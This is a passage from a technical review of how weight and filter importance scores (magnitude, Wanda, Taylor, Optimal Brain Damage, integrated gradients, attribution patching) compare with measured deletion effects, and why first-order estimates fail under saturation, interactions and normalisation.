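The figure of 0.901 for Optimal Brain Damage across all layers describes its squared scores, not the signed scores that pruned this network badly.

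Molchanov and colleagues also found that rankings go out of date as pruning proceeds. Computing scores once at the start worked significantly worse than recomputing them after each round, even with the oracle's scores. A correlation measured on the intact network therefore describes only the first round of removals.

On ImageNet, the gated first-order score was compared with magnitude and with the same group's 2016 Taylor score. Each table cell gives the average Spearman correlation within layers, followed by the correlation across all layers together.

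| Network | Gated first-order score | Magnitude | Taylor score of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870, 0.965 | 0.651, 0.587 | 0.586, 0.287 |
| VGG11 | 0.974, 0.999 | 0.603, 0.812 | 0.581, 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849, 0.932 | 0.737, 0.300 | 0.699, 0.472 |

The gated score agrees closely with the oracle on all three networks. This is strong evidence that a first-order estimate can rank filters well, but the result doesn't carry over to single weights.

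The VGG11 row also shows why we need both figures. The 2016 score has a correlation of 0.968 across the whole network but only 0.581 within layers. If some layers matter much more than others, a score can have a high overall correlation just by ranking the layers correctly. Suppose a network has ten layers of ten filters, and every filter in one layer matters more than every filter in the next. A score that ranks the layers correctly but reverses the order of the filters within each layer has a correlation of −1 in every layer and 0.98 overall.

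A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that a score gets the sizes of the effects right. For the gated score on VGG11, the Spearman correlation across all layers is 0.999, but the Pearson correlation, which depends on the values themselves, is 0.798.

### Different units, similar accuracy

Two rankings can disagree almost completely and still produce pruned networks that work about equally well. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) scored units with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a fixed amount of relevance at the output and passes it back through the network. In the version they used, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions.

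One study trained small networks, each with three layers of 1,000 hidden neurons, to classify points in a plane. It then compared the 250 neurons that LRP ranked lowest with the 250 that other scores ranked lowest, and did the same for the 250 ranked highest. The overlap is the share of neurons that two lists of 250 have in common. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 250/3,000, or 0.083.

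| Task | Magnitude, lowest 250 | Magnitude, highest 250 | Taylor, lowest 250 | Taylor, highest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.361 |
| Two circles | 0.033 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.389 |
| Four classes | 0.098 | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.312 |

On the first two tasks, magnitude and LRP agree about the most important neurons no more often than chance. Yeom and colleagues removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons without retraining. Pruning by magnitude or LRP still preserved the boundary between the classes well, while pruning by the Taylor score damaged it badly, even though the Taylor score agrees with LRP more often about the top neurons. A network with 3,000 neurons probably contains many different subsets that are good enough for such a simple task, so good accuracy after pruning doesn't show that a score identifies the neurons that mattered most.

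Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Yeom and colleagues recomputed each score with different small samples of points. On the two-crescents task, the Taylor score's top 250 neurons overlapped by only 0.508 between samples, compared with 0.926 for LRP. Because the Taylor ranking varies this much between samples, its overlap of 0.361 with the LRP ranking is less surprising.

LRP's Spearman correlation with itself was only 0.152, despite the stable lists. That figure probably doesn't cover all 3,000 neurons, because the correlation over the whole list should be about 0.4 if the top and bottom 250 are that stable and the order in between is random. The 0.152 may describe the order within a smaller selection.

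Retraining narrows the gaps further. Yeom and colleagues pruned 30% of the filters in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by magnitude, Taylor, gradient or LRP scores, then retrained. The four accuracies were between 93.05% and 93.42%. The choice of score mattered more under heavier pruning. When they removed 70% of the filters from a flower-classification network, the accuracies ranged from 70.53% to 74.59%.

### Single weights in small networks

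In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits and, at intervals during training, measured how deleting each of the 200 first-layer weights individually changed the loss. Each time, about 35% of these deletions lowered the loss.

He compared this oracle with first- and second-order estimates by drawing each ranking as a coloured map. The first-order map looked most like the oracle's, but he left a numerical comparison for later work.

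His pruning tests show that a good ranking of single deletions may help little when we delete many weights. Early in training, removing the ten weights with the lowest signed deletion effects reduced the loss. After about 1,000 training steps, removing the ten lowest increased it, sometimes by more than removing ten at random. When he removed 160 of the 200 weights, absolute scores worked better than signed ones, and magnitude usually worked best. Magnitude isn't an estimate of the deletion effect, so its success at removing 80% of a layer isn't evidence that it ranks single effects correctly.

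Laurent and colleagues also pruned single weights, but their result differed from Evci's. In a fully connected network on MNIST and in VGG11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first-order and quadratic estimates preserved the training loss about equally well, and both did better than magnitude. The pruning procedure may explain the difference. Laurent and colleagues pruned in up to 140 rounds and recomputed the scores each time, whereas Evci removed most of a layer in one step. More rounds greatly reduced the damage to the loss in Laurent and colleagues' experiments too.

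They then retrained the pruned networks and found that those whose loss had changed least after pruning did not necessarily perform best. Comparing accuracies after retraining is therefore a poor substitute for comparing rankings.

In *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression*, Baktash, Natale and Viennot (2019) pruned networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and three harder versions of it, retraining between rounds. Magnitude did at least as well as Optimal Brain Damage, and consistently better once very few weights remained, which is the reverse of what Le Cun and colleagues found on their digit network. But Baktash and colleagues report only accuracies, and retraining gave the surviving weights time to compensate for bad pruning choices, which limits what we can learn about how far the rankings disagree.

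*Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) measures overlap more directly, for dynamic sparse training, in which a network repeatedly drops some weights and grows others. It applies several criteria to the same network and compares the sets of weights that each would drop. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Magnitude and two other criteria, SET and MEST, select similar weights. SNIP, which uses gradient times weight, and a gradient-based sensitivity score select more varied ones. When each criterion was used in a separate training run from the same random seed, only about 23% of the weights kept in a fully connected network were common to all the runs. Some of that difference comes from the networks changing in different ways during training, rather than from the scores disagreeing about the same network.

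### Magnitude, Wanda and gradient scores in language models

For language models, magnitude's usual competitor is Wanda, which scores a weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of its input:

|w_ij| × ‖x_j‖,

where w_ij connects input j to output unit i, and ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of that input over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 with an input norm of 2 scores 2. Wanda's designers wanted to protect small weights on large inputs like the first one, as *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) explains.

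Wanda's score is a version of Optimal Brain Damage's saliency. For the squared error in a layer's output, each weight's curvature is proportional to ‖x_j‖², so the saliency is proportional to the square of Wanda's score and gives the same ranking. *Thanos* (2025) accordingly says that Wanda is to SparseGPT what Optimal Brain Damage is to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

*All-in-One* (2026) compares both scores with magnitude for single weights in layer 14 of two language models. The overlap is the share of pruned weights that magnitude pruning would also remove.

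| Model | Score | Overlap with magnitude | Spearman correlation with magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Wanda | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-4B | SparseGPT | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 0.942 | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 0.925 | 0.933 |

The agreement is high partly because all three scores depend on the weight's size. Wanda and SparseGPT both multiply that size by a factor shared by the whole column, so within a column they rank weights in the same order as size alone. Even an uninformative factor would leave a substantial correlation. If we multiplied each weight's size by an independent random number whose logarithm had the same variance as the logarithm of the sizes, the logarithms of the old and new scores would still have a correlation of about 0.71.

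The remaining disagreement can also involve many weights. If we remove half of a matrix with 10 million weights, an overlap of 0.917 leaves 415,000 pruned weights that magnitude would have kept. Random choices would overlap by 0.5. Datta and colleagues ruined a model with three billion weights by deleting only about 1,500 well-chosen ones.

Magnitude pruning and Wanda usually differ in how they group weights for ranking, as well as in how they score them. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) follows common practice by applying one magnitude threshold to all the linear layers of a model, while Wanda ranks weights separately within each row of a matrix. Magnitude pruning can therefore remove every weight in a row of small weights, where Wanda would remove only some. If Wanda gives a better model, we don't know how much of the improvement comes from the input norms in its score and how much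 from the grouping. The 2016 and 2019 results suggest that grouping can matter as much as the score.

Even scores that use only the weights can lead to very different results. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compares four ways to rank whole neurons in Llama-3.2-1B from their incoming weights. When the ranking used the variance of those weights, removing 10% of the neurons made the model collapse.

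Gradient scores for language models have fewer published agreement figures. *Wanda++* (2025) describes GBLM, which adds the gradient of the whole model's loss to Wanda's score, and proposes using gradients from one region of the model instead. Because both methods start from Wanda's score, we expect their rankings to resemble Wanda's, but better pruning results don't show how closely. In the masking study by Datta and colleagues, models broke when they lost weights chosen by gradient times weight but survived losing the same number chosen by magnitude. This is indirect evidence that the two rankings differ at the extremes.

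None of these language-model comparisons includes the oracle ranking, so the close agreement between Wanda and magnitude doesn't show that either ranks individual weights correctly.

### What a correlation hides

A rank correlation counts every weight equally, so in a large model it depends almost entirely on weights that hardly matter. Suppose a matrix has a million weights, and we want to find the thousand with the largest deletion effects. Here are three hypothetical scores.

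| Ranking produced by the score | Spearman correlation with the oracle | Share of the true top 1,000 found |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top 1,000 with the next 1,000, all else correct | 0.99999999 | 0% |
| Puts the top 1,000 last, all else in the correct order | 0.994 | 0% |
| Gets the top 1,000 right, all else in random order | About 0.003 | 100% |

In the second row, each of the top 1,000 weights moves down by 999,000 places, and each of the others moves up by 1,000. The squared differences add up to about 9.99 × 10^14. Multiplying by 6 and dividing by N³, which is 10^18, gives 0.006, so the correlation is 0.994. The correlation is high even though the score puts every weight we wanted to find at the bottom of the ranking, because those weights are only a thousandth of the list.

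The third score is excellent for finding critical weights, but it puts the other 999,000 weights in random order. Its correlation is therefore close to zero, and it is useless for deciding which half of the matrix to prune.

A comparison of two scores should report their top-k overlap, the number of weights in both top-k lists divided by k. The right k depends on the purpose. A search for critical weights might use the top 100 and the top 1,000, while a pruning study should compare the lowest-ranked weights, with k set to the number it plans to remove. Reporting the overlap at several values of k shows where the rankings start to agree, and reporting it separately for each layer shows whether the scores agree on individual weights or only on which layers matter most.

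Each overlap figure should be reported with the overlap expected by chance. For two random lists of k weights out of N, that is k/N, which is 0.001 for the top 1,000 of a million weights but 0.5 for half of them. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore far above chance in the first case but only slightly above it in the second. The Jaccard index has a different chance level, which *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives as (1 − s)/(1 + s) for the weights that remain after removing a share s, or about 0.026 when 95% are removed. Figures from the two measures are not directly comparable, since an overlap of 0.5 between two lists of equal length corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33.

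Top-k overlap counts every weight equally. If a score found 999 of the top 1,000 weights in Llama-7B but missed the super weight, whose deletion halves the model's accuracy, its overlap would still be 99.9%. Researchers who have measured the deletion effects can also add up the effects of the k weights that a score selects and divide by the total for the true top k. This ratio is low if the selected weights don't include the few with enormous effects.

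## Why first-order estimates fail

For the filters of ResNet-18, moving the gate to the other side of a normalisation layer cut the first-order score's correlation with the measured effect of removal from 0.955 to 0.275. A first-order estimate can also fail because deleting a weight is too large a step for the local slope to predict, because the output is saturated, or because weights deleted together interact. A remedy for one cause may not help with another, so it is worth identifying the cause.

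### One example for every score

Suppose a model with three weights computes

y = min(1, w_1 + w_2) + w_3,

and training has left the weights at 1.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The first two add up to 2, but the minimum caps their contribution at 1, so y = 1.3. A small change to w_1 or w_2 has no effect, so both have a slope of zero. The slope for w_3 is 1.

| Score | w_1 = 1.6 | w_2 = 0.4 | w_3 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
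| Magnitude | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times weight | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Absolute deletion effect, measured | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Diagonal curvature of the loss | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Rise in the loss on deletion, measured | 0.18 | 0 | 0.045 |

Deleting w_1 changes the output most because the capped sum falls to 0.4, while deleting w_2 has no effect because w_1 alone exceeds the cap. Gradient times weight instead ranks w_3 first and gives w_1 and w_2 the same score.

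Integrated gradients rank the weights correctly here. On the line from zero, w_1 + w_2 reaches the cap halfway, so both slopes are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying each weight by the average slope of 0.5 gives scores of 0.8 for w_1 and 0.2 for w_2. However, the score for w_2 measures its share of the credit rather than the effect of deleting it.

The last two rows use the loss ½(y − 1.3)², which is zero at the trained weights. Adding second derivatives does not help, because the curvature for w_1 and w_2 is also zero. If we treat y as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the true Fisher gives the same scores as the curvature. The empirical Fisher gives zero for all three weights, because the model fits its label exactly. Optimal Brain Surgeon needs to invert the Hessian, which is singular here. If we add a tiny constant to the diagonal to make it invertible,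 the scores are almost the same as those computed from the Hessian's diagonal alone.

### A step too large for the local slope

A smooth output can fail in a simpler way, when its slope changes between a weight's trained value and zero. We can check for this by dividing the curvature term of the Taylor expansion by the gradient term:

|½ w_i² H_ii| / |w_i g_i|.

A ratio near 0 means the slope hardly changes at first, while a ratio near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

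For the spam neuron's probability, the ratios are 0.69 for w_1 and 0.46 for w_2. The first-order estimate for w_2 is wrong by 44% of its own size, but the estimate for w_1, which has the higher ratio, is wrong by only 4% because higher-order terms happen to offset the curvature. So a high ratio is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same ratio to test attribution patching, a first-order method for activations. It approximates activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a second prompt and records the change in output. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This is the same kind of estimate as gradient times weight, but results for activations are only indirect evidence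 about parameters.

They computed the ratio for 3,600 estimates on attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Flagging every ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the flags were false alarms.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from later layers. The whole network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. If the same holds for weights, we cannot judge a weight's estimate by looking only at the unit it feeds.

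A more reliable correction is to split the deletion into smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. For w_1 in the spam neuron, the predicted fall in probability is 0.999 with one second-order step, 0.685 with two and 0.623 with five, while the measured fall is 0.612. Zhang and Wang prove that the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, provided the curvature changes smoothly.

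They tested this on naming the recipient of a gift and answering factual questions. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated gradients here follow a separate path for each component.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
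|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

On Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubles the error, much as it does for w_1, and taking five steps removes that increase. Integrating the slope along a component's own path should give its measured effect exactly if we use enough points. But the two multi-step methods both still have an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B, and using 35 points instead of 10 did not reduce the error on Pythia-410M. Much of the remaining error therefore probably has some cause other than step size.

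### Saturation and the choice of output

A logistic neuron whose only parameter is a weight of 8 outputs a probability of 0.9997 for an input of 1, which is on the flat upper part of the curve. Deleting the weight lowers the probability to 0.5, but a first-order estimate predicts almost no change because the slope at the trained value is nearly zero.

| Output function | Estimated change | Measured change |
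|---|---|---|
| Logit | −8 | −8 |
| Probability | −0.0027 | −0.4997 |
| Loss, if the model is right | +0.0027 | +0.693 |
| Loss, if the model is wrong | −8.00 | −7.31 |

The first-order estimate of the fall in probability is 186 times too small. Including curvature raises the estimate to 0.0134, which is still 37 times too small. For the logit, the first-order estimate is exact. The weight and the network are the same in every row, so whether the method works depends on the choice of output function.

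This is a good reason to prefer logits, but a logit can change without affecting any probability, as happens when a deletion lowers the logits of all possible answers by the same amount. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, but it requires choosing a second answer, and several may be plausible.

We can detect saturation by computing the slope at several reduced values of the weight. One reduced value may not be enough. In the three-weight example, halving w_1 leaves w_1 + w_2 at 1.2, still above the cap, and the slope becomes 1 only when w_1 drops below 0.6. Comparing the estimates for the probability and the logit takes less computation but detects saturation only at the output.

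### Saturated attention

Choosing a logit as the output doesn't remove saturation inside the network. An attention head scores each available position by comparing its key with a query from the current position. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With two positions, an attention weight is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a difference of 8 puts it on the same flat part of the curve as the neuron above. The parameters that compute the queries and keys then have tiny gradients, even if deleting some of them would shift the head's attention to the other position.

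*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for activations rather than parameters, in language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large measured effects. The paper's corrected method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax exactly with the replaced query or key, then uses gradients for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

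The AtP* paper also found errors from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.025, one-twentieth of the true value. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This disrupts the cancellation but takes one extra backward pass per layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

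Later methods change more of the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces local gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), only the backward pass differs. A typical rule replaces an activation function's slope with its output divided by its input. For the capped sum in the three-weight example, this replaces a slope of 0 with 1/2, so the scores become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. These match the scores from integrated gradients but require only one backward pass.

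Zhang and Wang argue that fixes for one kind of operation, including AtP*, are incomplete because curvature builds up across the later layers. First-order estimates may also be unreliable in new architectures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured patching effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and finds a correlation of 0.089. The reported p-value of 0.49 implies only about 60 comparisons, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher. The result may not carry over to individual weights, because replacing a layer's activations is a much larger change than deleting a weight.

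Braun and colleagues suggest that their parameter decomposition may be fragile partly because its attributions become unreliable when a saturated softmax shrinks the gradients. They propose using integrated gradients or learned masks instead. Bushnaq and colleagues later used random masks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another version, for language models, that searches for harmful combinations of masks.

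### Interactions between weights deleted together

Even perfect estimates of the effects of single deletions can add up to the wrong total for a group. Deleting w_1 and w_2 together from the three-weight model lowers the output by 1.0, but their separate effects add up to 0.6.

The joint effect of deleting two weights can also be smaller than the sum of their individual effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model multiplies a query by a key. The input is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Deleting either weight removes the whole 180, and gradient times weight estimates both effects correctly. The two estimates add up to 360, but deleting both weights removes only 180.

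Edin and colleagues use these numbers to estimate the effect of removing the input. Their estimate has the same double counting, which they correct by dividing the gradient by 2. Applied to the two weights, this correction would give each a score of 90. The scores would add up to the correct total for the pair, but each would be half the effect of deleting that weight alone.

They also describe what they call attention self-repair, in which redundant positions make the gradient vanish without any saturation. Let s_k be the attention weight on position k, and let h_k be the derivative of the output with respect to that attention weight. The derivative of the output with respect to the score of position j is

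s_j × Σ_k s_k (h_j − h_k).

Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and supply the same information. Then h_j = h_k and the derivative is zero. Removing either position also has no effect, because the softmax moves its weight to the other. Measuring single removals would therefore miss their importance too, as it does for other redundant parts.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that the gradient better approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests groups of connections, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 1.56 for the better version, which uses integrated gradients. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single components on 12 of 13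 tasks. These results are compatible because a method designed to estimate joint effects should not be expected to estimate single effects accurately.

Checking for an interaction takes one more forward pass. We delete the whole group and compare the change in output with the sum of the separate effects. If the two differ greatly, we can't predict the effect of deleting the group by adding up single-weight scores, however accurate they are.

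### Normalisation

Batch normalisation makes the scores of the weights into a unit cancel, and the same happens in any group of weights whose common scale has no effect on the output. Let w stand for the weights in such a group, so that multiplying them all by any positive number t leaves the output unchanged:

f(tw) = f(w).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left-hand side is Σ w_i g_i(tw). Setting t = 1 gives

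Σ w_i g_i = 0.

So the gradient-times-weight scores of the group add up to zero, whatever the weights do for the output.

For example, suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the normalisation layer divides the sum by this number. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the output is 3/5 = 0.6.

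| Deleted | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 = 3 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| w_2 = 4 | +0.384 | +0.4 |
| Both | 0 | −0.6 |

Deleting w_2 raises the output because the layer then divides by a smaller number. The single estimates have the right signs and roughly the right sizes. The estimate for the pair is useless, since it would be zero however large the output was. (The measured effect assumes that the layer adds a small constant to prevent division by zero, as most do.)

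The same argument covers much larger groups. In many language models, every block adds its output to a running total, and the model normalises this total before each block and before the final prediction. If we multiply the input embeddings and the output weights and biases of every block by t, the total grows by a factor of t everywhere and normalisation cancels the change. The scores of all these parameters therefore add up to almost zero, although deleting them would remove all information about the prompt. (This assumes that the model does not reuse its input embeddings to calculate the final logits.)

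Integrated gradients from zero are a poor remedy. Suppose the layer adds 0.00001 to the squared standard deviation. As the weights move in a straight line from zero to their trained values, the output rises from 0 to 0.599 in the first hundredth of the path and barely changes after that. With 50 steps, the simple average gives the two weights a total score of 0.0007. The trapezoidal rule, which includes the steep slope at zero, gives 9.5. The correct total is 0.6, so the completeness check would catch both errors.

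Edin and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example it stays at 5, and the estimated effect of deleting w_1 becomes −0.6, which is exact. The total for the pair is also correct. But the estimate for w_2 becomes 0, which is wrong. Deleting w_2 raises the output by 0.4, and the estimate misses this because the effect comes entirely from the change in the divisor.

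We can detect the problem by halving every weight in a group. If the output stays the same, the group's first-order total can't be used to predict the effect of deleting the group. Scoring the filter with a gate placed after the normalisation layer avoids the cancellation.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Computation | Helps with | Leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logit as the output function | No extra | Saturation at the output | Saturation inside the network |
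| Approximate diagonal curvature | About one more backward pass | Slopes that change steadily | Flat regions and interactions |
| Integrated gradients with m points | m backward passes for all weights | Saturation that ends somewhere along the path | Single deletion effects, and normalisation near zero |
| Measured deletion of k weights | k forward passes per input | Any error in those k single estimates | Weights outside the shortlist, and interactions |
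| Measured deletion of a group | One forward pass per group and input | The joint effect of that group | Each weight's share |

Smaller steps are less useful for parameters than Zhang and Wang's results suggest. Moving one weight to zero in five steps takes several forward and backward passes for that weight alone, while a single forward pass with the weight deleted gives the exact effect. Even one exact second-order correction takes more computation than that forward pass. Approximate curvature and integrated gradients are worth computing mainly because the same passes give estimates for every weight.

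When computation is limited, it is usually best to shortlist weights using a score that is quick to compute, then measure the effect of deleting each weight on the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend this approach for activations. They point out that measuring exposes any component that was overestimated, but an underestimated one may never reach the shortlist. In the three-weight example, a shortlist of one chosen by gradient times weight would contain w_3 and miss w_1.

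Combining the top weights from several scores reduces this risk. Magnitude and integrated gradients both rank w_1 first, so adding the top weight from either would be enough here. Kramár and colleagues also replace random subsets of the remaining components. For a given component, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with the average effect of subsets that don't, and use the difference to bound the size of any effect they missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions can weaken it.

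### Where first-order estimates are good enough

First-order estimates work best when the output is a logit and the change is small, such as deleting one of the thousands of weights that feed a unit. They can also work for larger parts. *How Important Is a Neuron?* compares several scores with how much the predicted class's logit changed when single filters were removed from Inception, using 100 photographs. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured changes, compared with 0.79 for a path method related to integrated gradients and 0.07 for activation alone. The paper describes the test as biased towards gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a slope, but that resemblance is an advantage for someone who wants to know the effect of single removals.

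The size of the part also matters. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods agreed with their learned ranking on attention heads but disagreed on whole feedforward blocks. For those blocks, replacing each one and measuring the effect gave results closer to the learned ranking. This may be because replacing a whole block is a larger step than replacing a head.

An estimate can rank components well even when it predicts the sizes of their effects poorly. On the factual task with Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had an average error of 52% for the most important components, yet its ranking of the attention heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking, the highest that Zhang and Wang report. On the naming task with GPT-2, its top 20 included 19 of the 20 most important heads. But it underestimated the remaining head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked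 it 27th instead of 7th, so anyone who measured only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed it.

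## What would show that a score is right

Researchers test importance scores in four main ways, and a score can pass one test but fail another. They can compare the scores with the measured effect of deleting each parameter alone, delete many parameters together and measure the loss, retrain the pruned network and measure its accuracy, or check whether the scores reveal a mechanism the researchers already knew about.

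### Four standards for one neuron

The three-input neuron from the section on curvature is small enough to run all four tests on. Its weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and its first two inputs are nearly identical. Suppose we know that the rule x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 generated the training data.

| Standard | Correct answer | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on deleting each weight | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 | Exact | 0.095, 0.095, 0.125 |
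| Rise in loss on deleting w_1 and w_2 together | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Rise in loss on deleting each weight, then retraining | 0.095, 0.095, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 | Exact |
| Weights in the rule behind the data | 1, 1, 0.5 | Right order | Wrong order |

(For the joint deletion, we add up the separate scores.)

Comparing a score with the effect of deleting each parameter alone gives the most direct evidence about individual parameters in a fixed model, but this test misses parts that have backups. Deleting many parameters together can reveal the backups, but it gives weaker evidence about each parameter. Accuracy after retraining is most useful to engineers who plan to retrain the model and least useful to people who want to explain the original network.

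Researchers can check a score against a known mechanism without relying on deletion. This test is fair only if the trained network uses that mechanism, and a network can learn to produce the same outputs in some other way.

### Pruning followed by retraining

*Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* examines whether a network's loss just after pruning predicts its accuracy after retraining. The researchers trained about 37,000 models. In the main experiments on image classifiers, they removed a random half of the filters in most layers, recorded the training loss, retrained the network and recorded its test accuracy. They repeated this with many random choices of filters and calculated the Kendall correlation between loss and accuracy. If a lower loss after pruning predicts higher accuracy after retraining, the correlation should be clearly negative, which they defined as a value below −0.2 with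 a p-value below 5%.

On a digit network with ten filters in each convolutional layer, they could try every way of pruning a single layer. When they removed two of a layer's ten filters, the correlations were between −0.60 and −0.76. The correlation weakened as they removed more filters, to −0.14 when they removed half the filters in all three layers. On larger networks it disappeared.

| Network and data | Correlation of pruned loss with final accuracy | Random choices that ended up better than the lowest-loss choice |
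|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

*Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* also tests two pruning scores on ResNet50 with CIFAR-100. The total magnitude of the removed filters had a correlation of −0.006 with final accuracy, and their total first-order Taylor score had a correlation of 0.046. The paper describes the first result as consistent with the idea behind magnitude pruning and the second as contradicting the idea behind Taylor pruning. But the p-values are 0.91 and 0.39, so neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and their signs don't support either conclusion.

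These correlations are limited evidence because the filters were chosen at random. A pruning score is supposed to find sets of filters that are much better to remove than random ones, and a random sample may contain no such sets. For example, the ten pruned versions of ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers, had training losses between 6.98 and 7.07, while a model that gives equal probability to all 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.91. All ten networks were useless before retraining, so we wouldn't expect small differences in their losses to predict much. The study is good evidence that loss does not distinguish between heavily damaged networks, but weaker evidence that carefully chosen filters are no better to remove than random ones.

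Almost all the evidence concerns filters or other large parts of a model. The one experiment on single weights compares four pruned versions of TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a small model for images and text. Their average scores after retraining differ by less than half a point, which is too little to support a conclusion.

In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, accuracy after a tenth of the usual retraining correlated strongly with accuracy after all of it, so engineers who retrain can run a short trial instead of predicting final accuracy from the loss. The paper's findings matter much less for explaining a fixed model, because retraining changes the surviving weights. The paper makes an exception for methods such as SparseGPT, which prune without retraining.

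### An impossibility theorem

A score can also have attractive mathematical properties and still fail to predict what a model will do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for input-feature scores that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties.

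The theorem concerns local counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, someone may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the probability that a model approves a loan. Suppose they must choose between two possible behaviours using only the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing can guarantee a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate across all the models allowed, so no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

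A feature can get the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one feature, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0. In model A, the output is half the feature, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. In model B, the output climbs to 2 when the feature reaches 1, then falls back to 1. Completeness forces the score to be 1 in both cases. But the models have different slopes at the current value, so raising the feature slightly raises A's output and lowers B's.

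The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the short range of interest and that the models can take many piecewise linear shapes, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on eight datasets. Integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they were also close to random guessing on images.

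We can construct a similar failure for parameters. Here are three possible output functions, all with w_1 = 2, w_2 = 1 and a baseline of zero. Each cell gives the values for w_1 and w_2, in that order.

| Output function | Integrated gradients | Gradient times weight | Fall in output on deleting each | Fall on deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1w_2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
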